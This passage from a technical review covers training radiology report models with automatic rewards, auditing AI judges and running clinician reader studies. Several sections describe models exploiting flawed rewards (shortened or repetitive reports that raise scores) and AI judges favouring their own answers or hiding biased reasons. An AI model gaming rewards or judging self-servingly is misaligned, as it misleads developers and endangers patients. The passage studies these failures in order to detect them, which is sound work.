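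BLEU can work as long as drafts with more familiar wording also tend to be more accurate, but it offers no protection once the drafts differ mainly in style.

*REVA-PO* adds two safeguards to GRPO. The first adjusts the drift penalty for each draft. Let $h$ be the frozen model's uncertainty about the words of the draft, scaled from 0 for the least uncertain draft in the group to 1 for the most uncertain. With the settings for MIMIC-CXR, the penalty's strength is

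$$\beta_i = \begin{cases} 0.05 + 0.05\,(1 - h) & \text{if the draft scores above the group's average} \\ 0.10 + 0.02\,h & \text{if it scores below the average} \end{cases}$$

A high-scoring draft with $h = 1$ gets half the usual penalty of 0.10, and a low-scoring one gets a penalty of 0.12. This leaves the model freer to learn from unusual drafts that score well.

The second safeguard resets both the model and its frozen copy every three epochs to the version with the best validation score so far. Without resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. Without any drift penalty, the reward fell towards zero early on. The full method reached a label F1 of 0.506, compared with 0.481 without resets and 0.484 with a constant drift penalty.

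These safeguards make training more stable, but they do not correct a flawed reward. A draft that exploits the score also scores above average, so it can get the lower penalty. The validation score consists almost entirely of wording scores, with RadGraph F1 counting only a tenth as much as each of them, so a version of the model that learned to exploit BLEU could become the new starting point.

### A monitoring routine

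Developers can look for all these failures with a fixed set of validation cases. Gundersen and colleagues saved and tested RadVLM every 20 steps of a 300-step run, which is frequently enough to find when a problem began.

| Check | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metric | A score of a different type from the reward | It stalls or falls while the reward rises |
| Length | Words relative to the reference report, including the longest and shortest reports | A steady move away from the reference length |
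| Repetition | Share of findings that a report states more than once | Any clear rise from the starting model |
| Rare findings | Recall for each finding separately | A fall that the average hides |
| Reading | Random reports, plus those with the highest rewards | Stock phrases, contradictions, vague or missing findings |

The RadGraph run would have failed several of these checks. The reward score rose slightly, but GREEN fell by 5.6 points, CheXbert's macro-average fell by 12.1, and the reports shrank by 55%.

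The held-out metric should work differently from the reward. If the reward compares wording, a score that counts clinical errors is a better check than another wording score. Gulluk and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning experiment with five random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.003 for RadGraph F1 and 0.004 for CheXbert F1, so a change as small as 0.005 may be noise. Scoring a fixed template of a normal report as a baseline also helps. Corbière and colleagues tested 13 CT models and found that most made a larger number of significant errors than such a template, because they invented more findings than they correctly reported. Several of the ten chest X-ray models did better than the template.

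Exact repetitions are easy to count, but finding paraphrased ones requires a tool that extracts findings. GREEN's count of matched findings is useful if developers record it separately from the final score. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), for example, reports that one model matched 253 more findings than another over 3,039 cases, or about one more in every 12 cases. If there are more matched findings than findings in the reference, the judge is probably counting some of them twice.

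Rare findings need a separate check because common ones dominate most averages. KTO training with GREEN as judge raised CheXagent's average CheXbert score, but the model's F1 for fractures fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Gundersen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL with RadCliQ without fine-tuning it on X-rays first. The model's micro-average rose from 35.3 to 47.4, but its macro-average, which gives every finding equal weight, rose only from 20.4 to 22.3.

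This check needs enough fracture cases to estimate recall reliably. At a recall of 0.5, the margin of error is about ±0.14 with 50 fractures in the validation set and about ±0.07 with 200. The check should also measure precision, because a model can raise its recall by over-reporting fractures.

Reading a sample of the model's reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. If an exploit appears in 5% of reports, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. The reports with the highest rewards are worth reading separately, because exploits tend to be more common among them. A developer can recognise repetition and gibberish, but checking whether a fluent report is true requires someone who can read the image.

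When several checks get worse together, the safest response is to return to the last good version of the model and change the reward before training further. A held-out metric loses its independence if developers use it for these decisions, so at least one should stay unused until training is over. For example, LC-GREEN was no longer an independent test of CheXalign once developers had used it to choose the settings.

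### What the routine misses

A held-out metric may miss the same errors as the reward. Most of the other scores in RadVLM's table are components of RadCliQ or closely related to them, so gains on those scores are not independent of the reward. GREEN is the best check in the table, but it also compares each draft with the reference report.

If the reference reports leave out a finding, all these scores can reward the model for leaving it out too. For example, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart, and a model that copies this habit will match their reports better. Checks on report length and repetition won't detect the omission, and neither will recall, because its labels come from the same reports. A reader who doesn't see the image won't notice it either.

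A reference-free score can expose some of these omissions because it is based on the image. Schwartz and colleagues tested RadRef on model-written reports for 100 studies that two radiologists had checked. When reports on the same image were ranked by missed findings, RadRef's tau with the radiologists was 0.295, not far below the 0.386 between the two radiologists. But RadRef relies on two models, MedGemma and a 7-billion-parameter version of RadVLM, to interpret the image, so it can miss an enlarged heart if both models miss it.

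A more dependable check is to test the model on a few hundred images that radiologists have reread without relying on the original reports. This requires some expert work, but far less than labelling the training data would. The same images can be used to test every later model, provided that nobody trains on them or uses them to choose settings.

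## Checking an AI judge for bias

Developers can also check the judge itself against images that radiologists have reread. They need more than its overall error rate, because random errors affect training very differently from errors that follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge picks the wrong report in 31% of preference pairs. If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, a perfect judge averages 1 and this judge averages 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. In general, an error rate of $e$ multiplies the average preference by $1 - 2e$. If the errors are random, the labels still favour the better reports, but more weakly, and more pairs can compensate. With this judge, detecting a preference as reliably as with a perfect one takes about $1/0.38^2 \approx 7$ times as many pairs.

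A systematic error is in the same direction each time. The table compares two hypothetical judges that each label 1,000 pairs. One makes random errors, and the other tends to pick the longer report.

| Pairs | Correct labels, random errors | Correct labels, liking for length |
|---|---|---|
| Better report is longer (500) | 345 | 500 |
| Better report is shorter (500) | 345 | 190 |
| All (1,000) | 690 | 690 |

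Both judges are right 69% of the time. But when the better report is shorter, the judge that favors longer reports picks the worse one in 310 of 500 pairs (62%). A model trained on that judge's labels learns to favor length over accuracy, and adding more pairs labeled by the same judge reinforces this preference.

Many audits report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_c$ that chance alone would produce:

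$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common options, $p_c$ is 0.5 and kappa equals $1 - 2e$, so both judges in the table have a kappa of 0.38. To find the bias, a developer has to break the errors down by features that should not matter, such as length.

### Agreement with clinicians on medical images

In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models as judges. They took questions about medical images from five public datasets, kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer, and had medical professionals refine or remove unsuitable ones. This left 1,026 cases from 13 organ systems. For each case, they collected answers from 12 models and picked two at random. Three general practitioners then chose the better answer on six criteria, including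 accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness.

The best judge, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the practitioners 68.9% of the time, the rate used in the example above. Medical models reached only about 55%, and guessing would give 50%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL reached 65.0%, so medical training alone does not make a model a good judge. The figures also include a criterion for creativity, which has little to do with whether a report is correct.

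Ding and colleagues checked how consistently the three practitioners judged 84 uncertain cases. At least two of them always agreed, which is bound to happen when three people choose between two options. It is more informative that all three agreed on most of the criteria.

All 32 models are now old. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which a judge's preferences matched those of radiologists in 79.1% of comparisons (kappa 0.58), while two radiologists matched each other in 85.1% (kappa 0.71). If the judge's errors were random, training would need about three times as many pairs, rather than seven times as many. However, the test had only 50 cases and covered patient education rather than scan reporting.

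A newer or larger judge does not always agree with experts more often. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) used three judges to check whether answers about medical images meant the same as the correct answers. In 27 of the 55 cases where the judges disagreed, GPT-5 rejected an answer that the two Qwen models accepted, and the expert agreed with the Qwen models in 23 of those 27. GPT-5's errors in these cases were systematic, tending towards strictness.

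In *MedGEN-Bench*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) audited a judge that reads the image itself. The judge, a medical vision-language model called Lingshu-32B, used a checklist to score 1,000 cases from 1 to 5. Three clinicians, from radiology, ultrasonography and pathology, rated the cases on the same scale. The table reports agreement as weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

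| Rating | Average gap in points | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.632 | 0.595 |
| Anatomical accuracy | 1.02 | 0.565 | 0.516 |
| Accuracy of clinical findings | 1.19 | 0.553 | 0.484 |
| Compliance with the instruction | 1.04 | 0.564 | 0.543 |
| Consistency of image and text | 0.99 | 0.658 | 0.586 |
| No invented or missing content | 1.21 | 0.550 | 0.478 |

Agreement was moderate overall. It was weakest on clinical findings and on invented or missing content, the two ratings that matter most for a report. The cases included edited and generated images as well as written answers, so agreement on text alone may differ.

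The judge was also more lenient without a reference answer, scoring answers to questions 0.33 points higher on average, probably because some wrong answers sounded plausible. When Yang and colleagues replaced the images in another test, the score for clinical findings fell by 2.10 points with a blank image but by only 0.42 with another image of the same type. Many answers may still have fitted the new image. The judge may also be better at detecting a missing image than a wrong one. That would be a problem for a report reward, which depends on telling one patient's scan from another's.

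### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI judge can agree with a clinician by accident. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect when a chatbot's answer to a patient omits something important. The study combined three models with three kinds of rubric (written scoring instructions). One test set had 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the omissions. The other had 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, which has scoring criteria written by clinicians.

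The judges had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.66, where AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. Clinicians using the judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers.

When the AI judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases, overlapped partly in 45.2%, and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning that weights could drop on the abdomen, and the judge's was missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care.

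These percentages depend on further AI judgments. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also assessed whether the reasons matched, using examples that two of the researchers had labelled. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 applied the clinicians' criteria to assess which answers were complete. The experiments used only text.

When the judge and the radiologist have different reasons for the same verdict, the difference matters in training, even though DPO uses only the verdict. Suppose a radiologist prefers one draft because it mentions a nodule, and the judge prefers it because it recommends a follow-up scan. The label is correct, but the judge will also favour drafts that recommend a scan and miss the nodule. As the model learns to recommend follow-up scans in every draft, the judge stops agreeing with the radiologist.

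### A judge's preference for its own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question on five criteria and ranked them from 1 (best) to 8. The answers were anonymous and appeared in random order.

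A model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. To separate the two, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Let $r_{kqj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and let $J$ be the number of judges. The bias is

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{k \ne j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

The first term is the average rank from the other judges, and the second is the rank from the answer's own author. If the others put an answer in fourth place on average and its author puts it in second, the bias is +2. We can write each rank as $a_{qj} + b_{kqj}$, where $a_{qj}$ depends only on the answer and $b_{kqj}$ on how judge $k$ views it. The answer's quality cancels because $a_{qj}$ appears once in each term, so subtraction removes it.

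Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The average ranks in the table are calculated from the published win rates.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place the others gave them | Bias in places | Bias in points (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
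| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so this measure could show a bias of at most about one place when Claude Opus 5 judged its own answers. The measured bias was very close to that limit, so the model's preference for its own answers may be stronger than the table shows.

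Ranks and points can also lead to different conclusions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, which suggests it marks all answers strictly. For training, the ranks matter more, because DPO and GRPO use only the differences between answers to the same input.

The bias was about the same without the five criteria (+1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions). It fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when the judges could see who had written each answer. Hiding the names therefore doesn't prevent the bias, and the judges probably respond to features of the text such as style or reasoning. The bias was smallest for radiology questions, at 0.91 places, but the differences between specialties could be due to chance. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the bias was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

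Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the model that wrote an answer judged it correctly while the other judges were wrong. A model that has learned a false statement may write it in an answer and then approve it as a judge. That would count as self-preference here, and it would be more dangerous than favoring a familiar style.

### When the judge is related to the trained model

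Ansari and colleagues studied only the judging of text, so their results do not show what happens when a related judge is used to train an image model. Some consequences can still be inferred from how the training works.

If a judge adds a fixed bonus to the score of anything written by the model being trained, the bonus does no harm when all the drafts come from that model, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score and DPO compares two drafts that both carry the bonus. The bonus matters when a pair sets the model's draft against another author's text, such as a radiologist's report. A judge related to the model could then prefer the draft even if the report is more accurate. The bonus may also be larger for drafts with phrasing more familiar to the judge, and training would then push the model towards the judge's style.

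Blind spots that the judge shares with the model are harder to remove. If both misread an image in the same way, the judge will accept the mistake in every draft, and comparing their verdicts will not expose it because they agree.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that standard agreement measures cannot distinguish accurate judgment from this kind of shared ignorance. Of the 49 healthcare studies it reviewed, 36 used a GPT model as judge, and 27 of those used only GPT models. Only two studies tested whether the judge favoured answers from its own model family. Most of the 49 used judges for evaluation, and just three used them in reinforcement learning.

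A judge's relationship to the model it rates can also distort the final evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines judges that rate student models trained on text from the judge's own model, and treats the judges' preference for those students as contamination. A report model trained on GPT-4o's preferences should therefore not have GPT-4o as its only evaluator. The effect is not always large. MediX-R1 used Qwen judges for both reward and evaluation, and replacing the evaluator with a GPT model barely changed the results.

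### Length, polish and misread tasks

Longer answers tended to do better in both settings Ansari and colleagues studied. For the physicians' questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places and 0.59 points. For the consultations, the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so this doesn't prove a bias. Ansari and colleagues cite a clearer test, in which long answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

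Radiology developers can run a similar test by adding sentences with no new information to a report and scoring it again. Any rise in the score is an error, and the repetition test on GREEN described earlier found such a rise. Yet of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, only one tested for bias toward longer text.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that judges may also mistake fluent writing for accuracy, good organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for competence. In one study of clinical summaries, judges were poor at detecting invented facts, and some tracked the experts' ratings less closely than BERTScore did.

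AI judges may also misinterpret clinical language even when they can write it fluently. When checking diagnosis codes, some judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled past illnesses. Such errors would matter in radiology, where "old rib fracture" and "rib fracture" call for different care.

AI judges can also hallucinate, describing an answer incorrectly or inventing flaws in it. One prototype meant to check solutions to a matching task changed the task instead. Small changes in the prompt can make a judge stricter or more lenient, so an audit applies only to the exact prompt and model version tested.

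Average agreement hides much of a judge's bias. Li, Li and colleagues compared agreement rates for 13 studies, in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. But one judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases agreed with the majority of experts in only 51%. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked original medical concepts and 0.24 after the researchers altered them. Testing a reward on altered text is useful because training also produces text that the original audit did not contain.

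### Bias by patient group and language

Very few studies test whether medical AI judges treat patient groups differently. Of the 49 studies in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, only one examined bias by race, gender or socioeconomic status. No such test seems to exist for a judge that rewards chest X-ray reports. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared UniRG-CXR's results by sex, age and race, but they used RadCliQ to test the model and did not test RadCliQ itself.

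An AI judge may be biased, as related systems have been. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites a study in which chest X-ray models overlooked disease more often in female, younger, Black and Hispanic patients and in those insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. A judge with the same weakness would more often treat correctly reported findings in these patients as invented. Training on its scores could teach the report model to leave such findings out. Outside medicine, *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in generated images predict the scores reward models give those images.

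Only some group differences in reward are harmful in training. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model for text scored identical responses to prompts that differed only in race or gender. On average, the reward was 0.24 higher with the white prompt than with the black one, and 0.24 higher with the male prompt than with the female one. GRPO would remove such a difference if it were the same for every response, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt.

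But each response also scored higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not remove this bonus, so it rewards the model for tailoring its responses to the patient's group. Tailoring can be right when sex or age affects the diagnosis, but it is a fault when the group is irrelevant.

A developer can test a text-based judge by changing the patient's sex or race in the case description and leaving the report unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which audits a system that scores customer-service calls, measures the effect of such swaps by the share of verdicts that change and the average size of the score change. *Instability Floors* (2026) adds that the audit must measure how often the verdict changes when the same case is rerun. If 8% of verdicts change after the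 swap and 7% change on a rerun, there is little sign of bias. The direction of the changes also matters, because a consistent drop for one group remains after random changes cancel out.

Developers should swap the detail only in cases where it is clinically irrelevant. CRIMSON, for example, is designed to take the patient's age into account. A judge that reads images needs a different test, because nobody can change a patient's sex on a real X-ray and keep everything else the same. Developers can instead compare the judge's errors between patient groups, using findings that radiologists have confirmed on the image.

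Reading an AI judge's explanations is not enough to detect its bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels such as the author's age or education changed an average of about 18% of verdicts on one general dataset and 23% on another. The explanations almost never mentioned the author's age, even when it had a large effect.

There is slightly more evidence on language, all of it from text:

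| Source | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) | English, Chinese | Judge and trained annotators disagreed on 3.9% of items in English and 5.3% in Chinese |
| *HealMed* (2026) | Chinese, Japanese, Thai | Scores within 0.13 points of the experts' in Thai, but up to 0.76 points lower in another language |

The gap between English and Chinese is barely larger than chance would explain, and *HealMed* had 15 questions per language. The results show no simple decline from widely used languages to others, but Li, Li and colleagues cite a study in which judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that many studies pool their languages or rely on a judge's record in English, which would hide such a decline. A hospital that writes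 its reports in another language therefore needs to test the judge in that language.

### Remedies and their evidence

Randomising the order of the answers is the easiest remedy. If a judge tends to pick the first answer it reads, random order turns this systematic error into random error, which averages out over more pairs. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts removes more of the error but requires twice as many judgements. Neither step stops a judge from favouring its own answers. Ansari and colleagues used random order and also corrected for the remaining effect of position, but the bias of 1.22 places did not change.

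A judge from another model family avoids direct self-preference. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend this and advise using several families where errors could harm patients. Judges from different families can still make the same mistakes, since their developers may have trained them on much of the same public text. Developers should measure how often two judges are wrong on the same cases before treating them as independent.

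The value of a panel depends on how much its judges' errors overlap. If three judges are each right 69% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 77% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right 69% of the time. A panel also reduces the effect of one judge's bias. When one of eight judges moves its own answer up by 1.22 places, that answer's average rank across the panel changes by only 0.15. But a panel does not reduce a preference for longer answers that all the judges share.

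In the review by Li, Li and colleagues, panels of AI judges had some of the highest rates of agreement with experts, at 90% and 96% in two studies. The well-defined tasks in those studies may explain part of this result, and the reviewers know of no large experiment that compares panels with single judges on the same clinical task.

*From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) gives some direct evidence for medical images. Three AI judges and five medical reviewers, all blinded to which model wrote each answer, ranked the same model first on all three criteria. But a training reward has to rank several similar drafts from one model, which is much harder than choosing the best of three models.

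The judges in that experiment also had human-checked reference answers. A reference gives the judge facts it might not be able to read from the image, and Lingshu-32B's lower scores in the *MedGEN-Bench* test suggest that this makes a judge less lenient towards plausible mistakes. But the judge also inherits any errors in the reference. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), two annotators both marked about 6% of the reference answers in a sample as wrong. Radiology reports also leave out many true findings, so a reference taken from a report can replace the judge's bias with the habits of the radiologist who wrote it.

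Rubrics have a mixed record. Ansari and colleagues found that they did not reduce self-preference. DeLucia and colleagues found that more detailed rubrics and worked examples made judges flag more answers as incomplete, but did not reliably help them identify which answers were incomplete. Adding worked examples to the simplest rubric raised the AUC on HealthBench from 0.53 to 0.63 for one model and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 for another.

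Case-specific criteria seem to work better. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, the judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of rubric items. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on online consultations in China, had judges from three model families score one model's answers to 200 cases with images. Their average scores differed by less than 3%. This shows that the judges applied the criteria consistently, but they could still have misread an image in the same way.

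The 200 cases needed 1,797 criteria, or about nine each. At that rate, a training set of 100,000 images would need about 900,000. Writing them would take clinicians far more work than choosing between two reports, so detailed rubrics are more practical for auditing a judge than for scoring every draft in training.

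## Testing the trained model with clinicians

A judge that passes its audit can still reward the wrong things once training has changed the reports, so developers eventually have to show the trained model's reports to clinicians. In a reader study, clinicians follow a set protocol to assess a model's outputs on real cases. Developers use these studies to find out whether people who can see the image consider the reports better, safer or quicker to correct than the alternative.

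Reference-based scores cannot show whether a model writes better reports than radiologists, because under these scores a model can at best match the radiologist's report. Schwartz and colleagues avoided this problem by having two radiologists mark false findings and omissions in 100 model-written reports and in the radiologist-written reports on the same images.

Readers also need to see the image because a model's reports can improve without its image analysis improving. In *Beyond Language Optimization*, GRPO made Qwen3-VL's reports more accurate, but accuracy was nearly the same whether the image encoder was trained or frozen. Some of the gain may therefore come from better prediction of what reports usually contain.

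### Choosing the comparison

What a reader study can show depends mainly on what the clinicians compare the model with.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same model before the reward training | Did the training improve the reports? |
| Another developer's model | Which system writes better reports? |
| The radiologist's original report | How far is the model from current practice? |
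| A radiologist working without a draft | Does the draft save time or change the number of errors? |

Results are hard to interpret without a human comparison. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. Without the second figure, the AI's acceptance rate would look poor. Results also depend on the choice of cases. In another study in the review, at least half of the raters judged the AI report equal to or better than the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset, but in only 56.1% from another.

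Radiologists are best able to notice a missed finding, while the doctors who order scans can judge whether a report helps them. Either group should read the reports in random order, without knowing who wrote them. Blinding is seldom perfect, since a report containing "unchanged since yesterday" was probably written by someone who had yesterday's scan.

An average rating can hide a dangerous mistake, so clinicians should also record how serious each error is. Lim and colleagues used RADPEER, a scale radiologists use to grade each other's misses by how understandable they are and whether they matter for the patient. In one case, a 26-year-old man with chest pain had a large right pneumothorax, which the model Lingshu did not report but the other models did.

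### UniRG-CXR against three other systems

Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four radiologists, two from the United States and one each from Canada and India, evaluate reports by UniRG-CXR and three other systems. All had five to ten years of experience, and they could see the X-ray and any earlier scan. They rated overall quality, completeness and factual accuracy, and listed the errors in each report. The last two columns count only clinically significant errors.

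| System | Overall | Completeness | Factual accuracy | All errors per report | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.533 | 1.283 |

UniRG-CXR ranked first on every measure, with its clearest lead in factual accuracy. It still averaged 1.17 clinically significant errors per report, and three quarters of these were omissions. For an elderly man with suspected aspiration, its report listed only a small right pleural effusion and an opacity in the right lung. One radiologist counted six significant omissions, including a second effusion, an enlarged heart and a feeding tube.

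The published results table does not give the number of cases, but the averages in its last two columns are all multiples of 1/120, which would fit 30 cases each read by all four radiologists. If so, UniRG-CXR's reports received 35 marks for significant false findings and GPT-5's received 59. The difference of 24 could come from as few as six errors, each marked by all four radiologists.

The radiologists also ranked GPT-5 higher than the automatic score did. They put it second, but 1/RadCliQ put it last of the four models on both datasets from hospitals outside UniRG-CXR's training data. On IU-Xray, for example, GPT-5 scored 1.12, while MedVersa and MedGemma each scored 1.48. The radiologists may have read cases from a different dataset, so the comparison is not exact. A likely explanation is that GPT-5 had not learned how reports in these datasets are phrased, and RadCliQ penalises differences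 in phrasing more than radiologists do. If so, RadCliQ exaggerates UniRG-CXR's lead over a general-purpose model.

Agreement between the radiologists was moderate, with an average correlation of 0.54 across the three ratings. One pair of readers, an American and an Indian, had both the highest correlation (0.66, for completeness) and the lowest (0.46, for factual accuracy). Correlation does not measure differences in strictness. If one reader always gave one point less than another, their ratings would still correlate perfectly.

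The study supports the claim that UniRG-CXR writes better reports than these rivals. It cannot show how much the combined reward contributed, because the four systems also differ in size, training data and starting model.

### How little ten images can exclude

Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, compared their system, MARL-Rad, with the radiologists' original reports. MARL-Rad uses four models, all starting from MedGemma. Three describe the left, right and centre of the chest, and the fourth combines their notes into a report. All four receive the same reward, the sum of a CheXbert score, RadGraph F1 and a measure of word overlap.

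Six physicians looked at ten images from MIMIC-CXR. For each image, they read MARL-Rad's report and the original report in random order, without knowing which was which, and compared them on completeness, correctness, conciseness, readability and clinical utility. Overall, the physicians slightly preferred MARL-Rad's reports, but the vote was nearly even. Baba and colleagues describe the two sets of reports as clinically comparable.

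A balanced vote on ten images is weak evidence of that. Six physicians voting on ten images give 60 votes, but votes on the same image are not independent, because a poor report tends to lose with everyone. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two physicians' votes on the same image, the 60 votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60}{1 + 5\rho}$$

independent ones. The 95% margin of error around an even split is then roughly $0.98/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

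| Correlation between physicians | Equivalent independent votes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | ±13 points |
| 0.3 | 24 | ±20 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 points |

If the physicians' votes have a correlation of 0.3, physicians in general might prefer MARL-Rad's reports anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time. Adding more physicians would do little to narrow this range because their votes are correlated. Using about 100 images, with one vote on each, would reduce the margin to ±10 percentage points.

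A test on ten images reveals even less about rare, dangerous errors. If a system makes such an error in a share $p$ of its reports, the chance of seeing none in ten reports is $(1-p)^{10}$, which falls to 5% only when $p$ reaches 26%. So ten flawless reports would be compatible with a dangerous error in one report out of four. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 reports without such an error.

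The comparison may also have disadvantaged the original reports, because a physician who sees only the current image cannot confirm a report's statements about changes since an earlier scan.

The physicians did not read any reports that MedGemma wrote before the training, so they could not tell whether it had improved. Baba and colleagues still suggest that the vote reflects more than overfitting to the automatic scores. Those scores are mixed evidence of improvement, because RadGraph F1, which was in the reward, rose from 0.209 to 0.316, while GREEN, which was not, rose only from 0.388 to 0.398.

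### The same model before and after training

The most direct test of automatic feedback asks clinicians to compare reports from the same model before and after training. Samokhin and colleagues ran this test on their method, which uses random reports as the rejected ones. Their radiologist preferred the trained model's report in 33 of the 40 cases that were not ties. If the radiologist had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 20,000 such tests.

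The radiologist's preference was much clearer than the change in the score. Inverted RadCliQ for this model on MIMIC-CXR rose only from 0.807 to 0.820, and BERTScore fell slightly. However, the paper's description of the test does not mention blinding. The radiologist judged clinical quality and the completeness of the findings, criteria that may favour the trained model's more detailed reports. A count of false findings would show whether the extra detail was accurate.

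Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in *DobicVLM*. They fine-tuned MedGemma on about 1,000 chest X-rays from one health facility and then trained it with GRPO. The reward weighted word overlap with the radiologist's impression at 0.35, use of the right headings at 0.30, mention of listed anatomical terms at 0.30 and length at 0.05. Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, rated anonymised reports on 69 other cases against the radiologist's report. The table gives the share of ratings in which the physician accepted the report on each criterion.

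| Criterion | MedGemma | After both training stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate impression | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Medical terminology | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| Few invented findings | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Completeness | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Appropriate referral | 48.3% | 30.9% |

The gain in accurate impressions was at most three ratings. Completeness fell slightly even though nearly a third of the reward was for mentioning anatomy, which suggests that naming a structure is a poor substitute for describing it. The only large change was the drop in appropriate referrals, which Adewuyi and colleagues attribute to the reward's focus on the impression, since no part of the reward covered advice on follow-up.

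The physicians did not rate the fine-tuned model before GRPO, so either stage may have caused these changes. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that GRPO encouraged unsupported details, but fine-tuning on a small set of reports could have done the same.

The DPO experiment on references to earlier scans gives the clearest sign of a target improving while clinicians' ratings got worse. The version that removed the most references also had the most reports with major errors, though the increase was only seven reports.

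### Time saved when radiologists edit drafts

A draft with errors may still be useful if a radiologist can correct it faster than they could write a new report. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*. They first trained their model on reports that a language model had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for naming the same abnormalities as the labels extracted from the original report and penalizing very short answers.

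Two radiologists read ten cases, eight of them abnormal. They first dictated a report without help, then saw the case again with the model's list of abnormalities, and finally with its full reasoning and a draft report that they could copy and edit. For abnormal cases, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes without help to 2.5 minutes with the draft. For normal cases it hardly changed, probably because radiologists already start those from a template.

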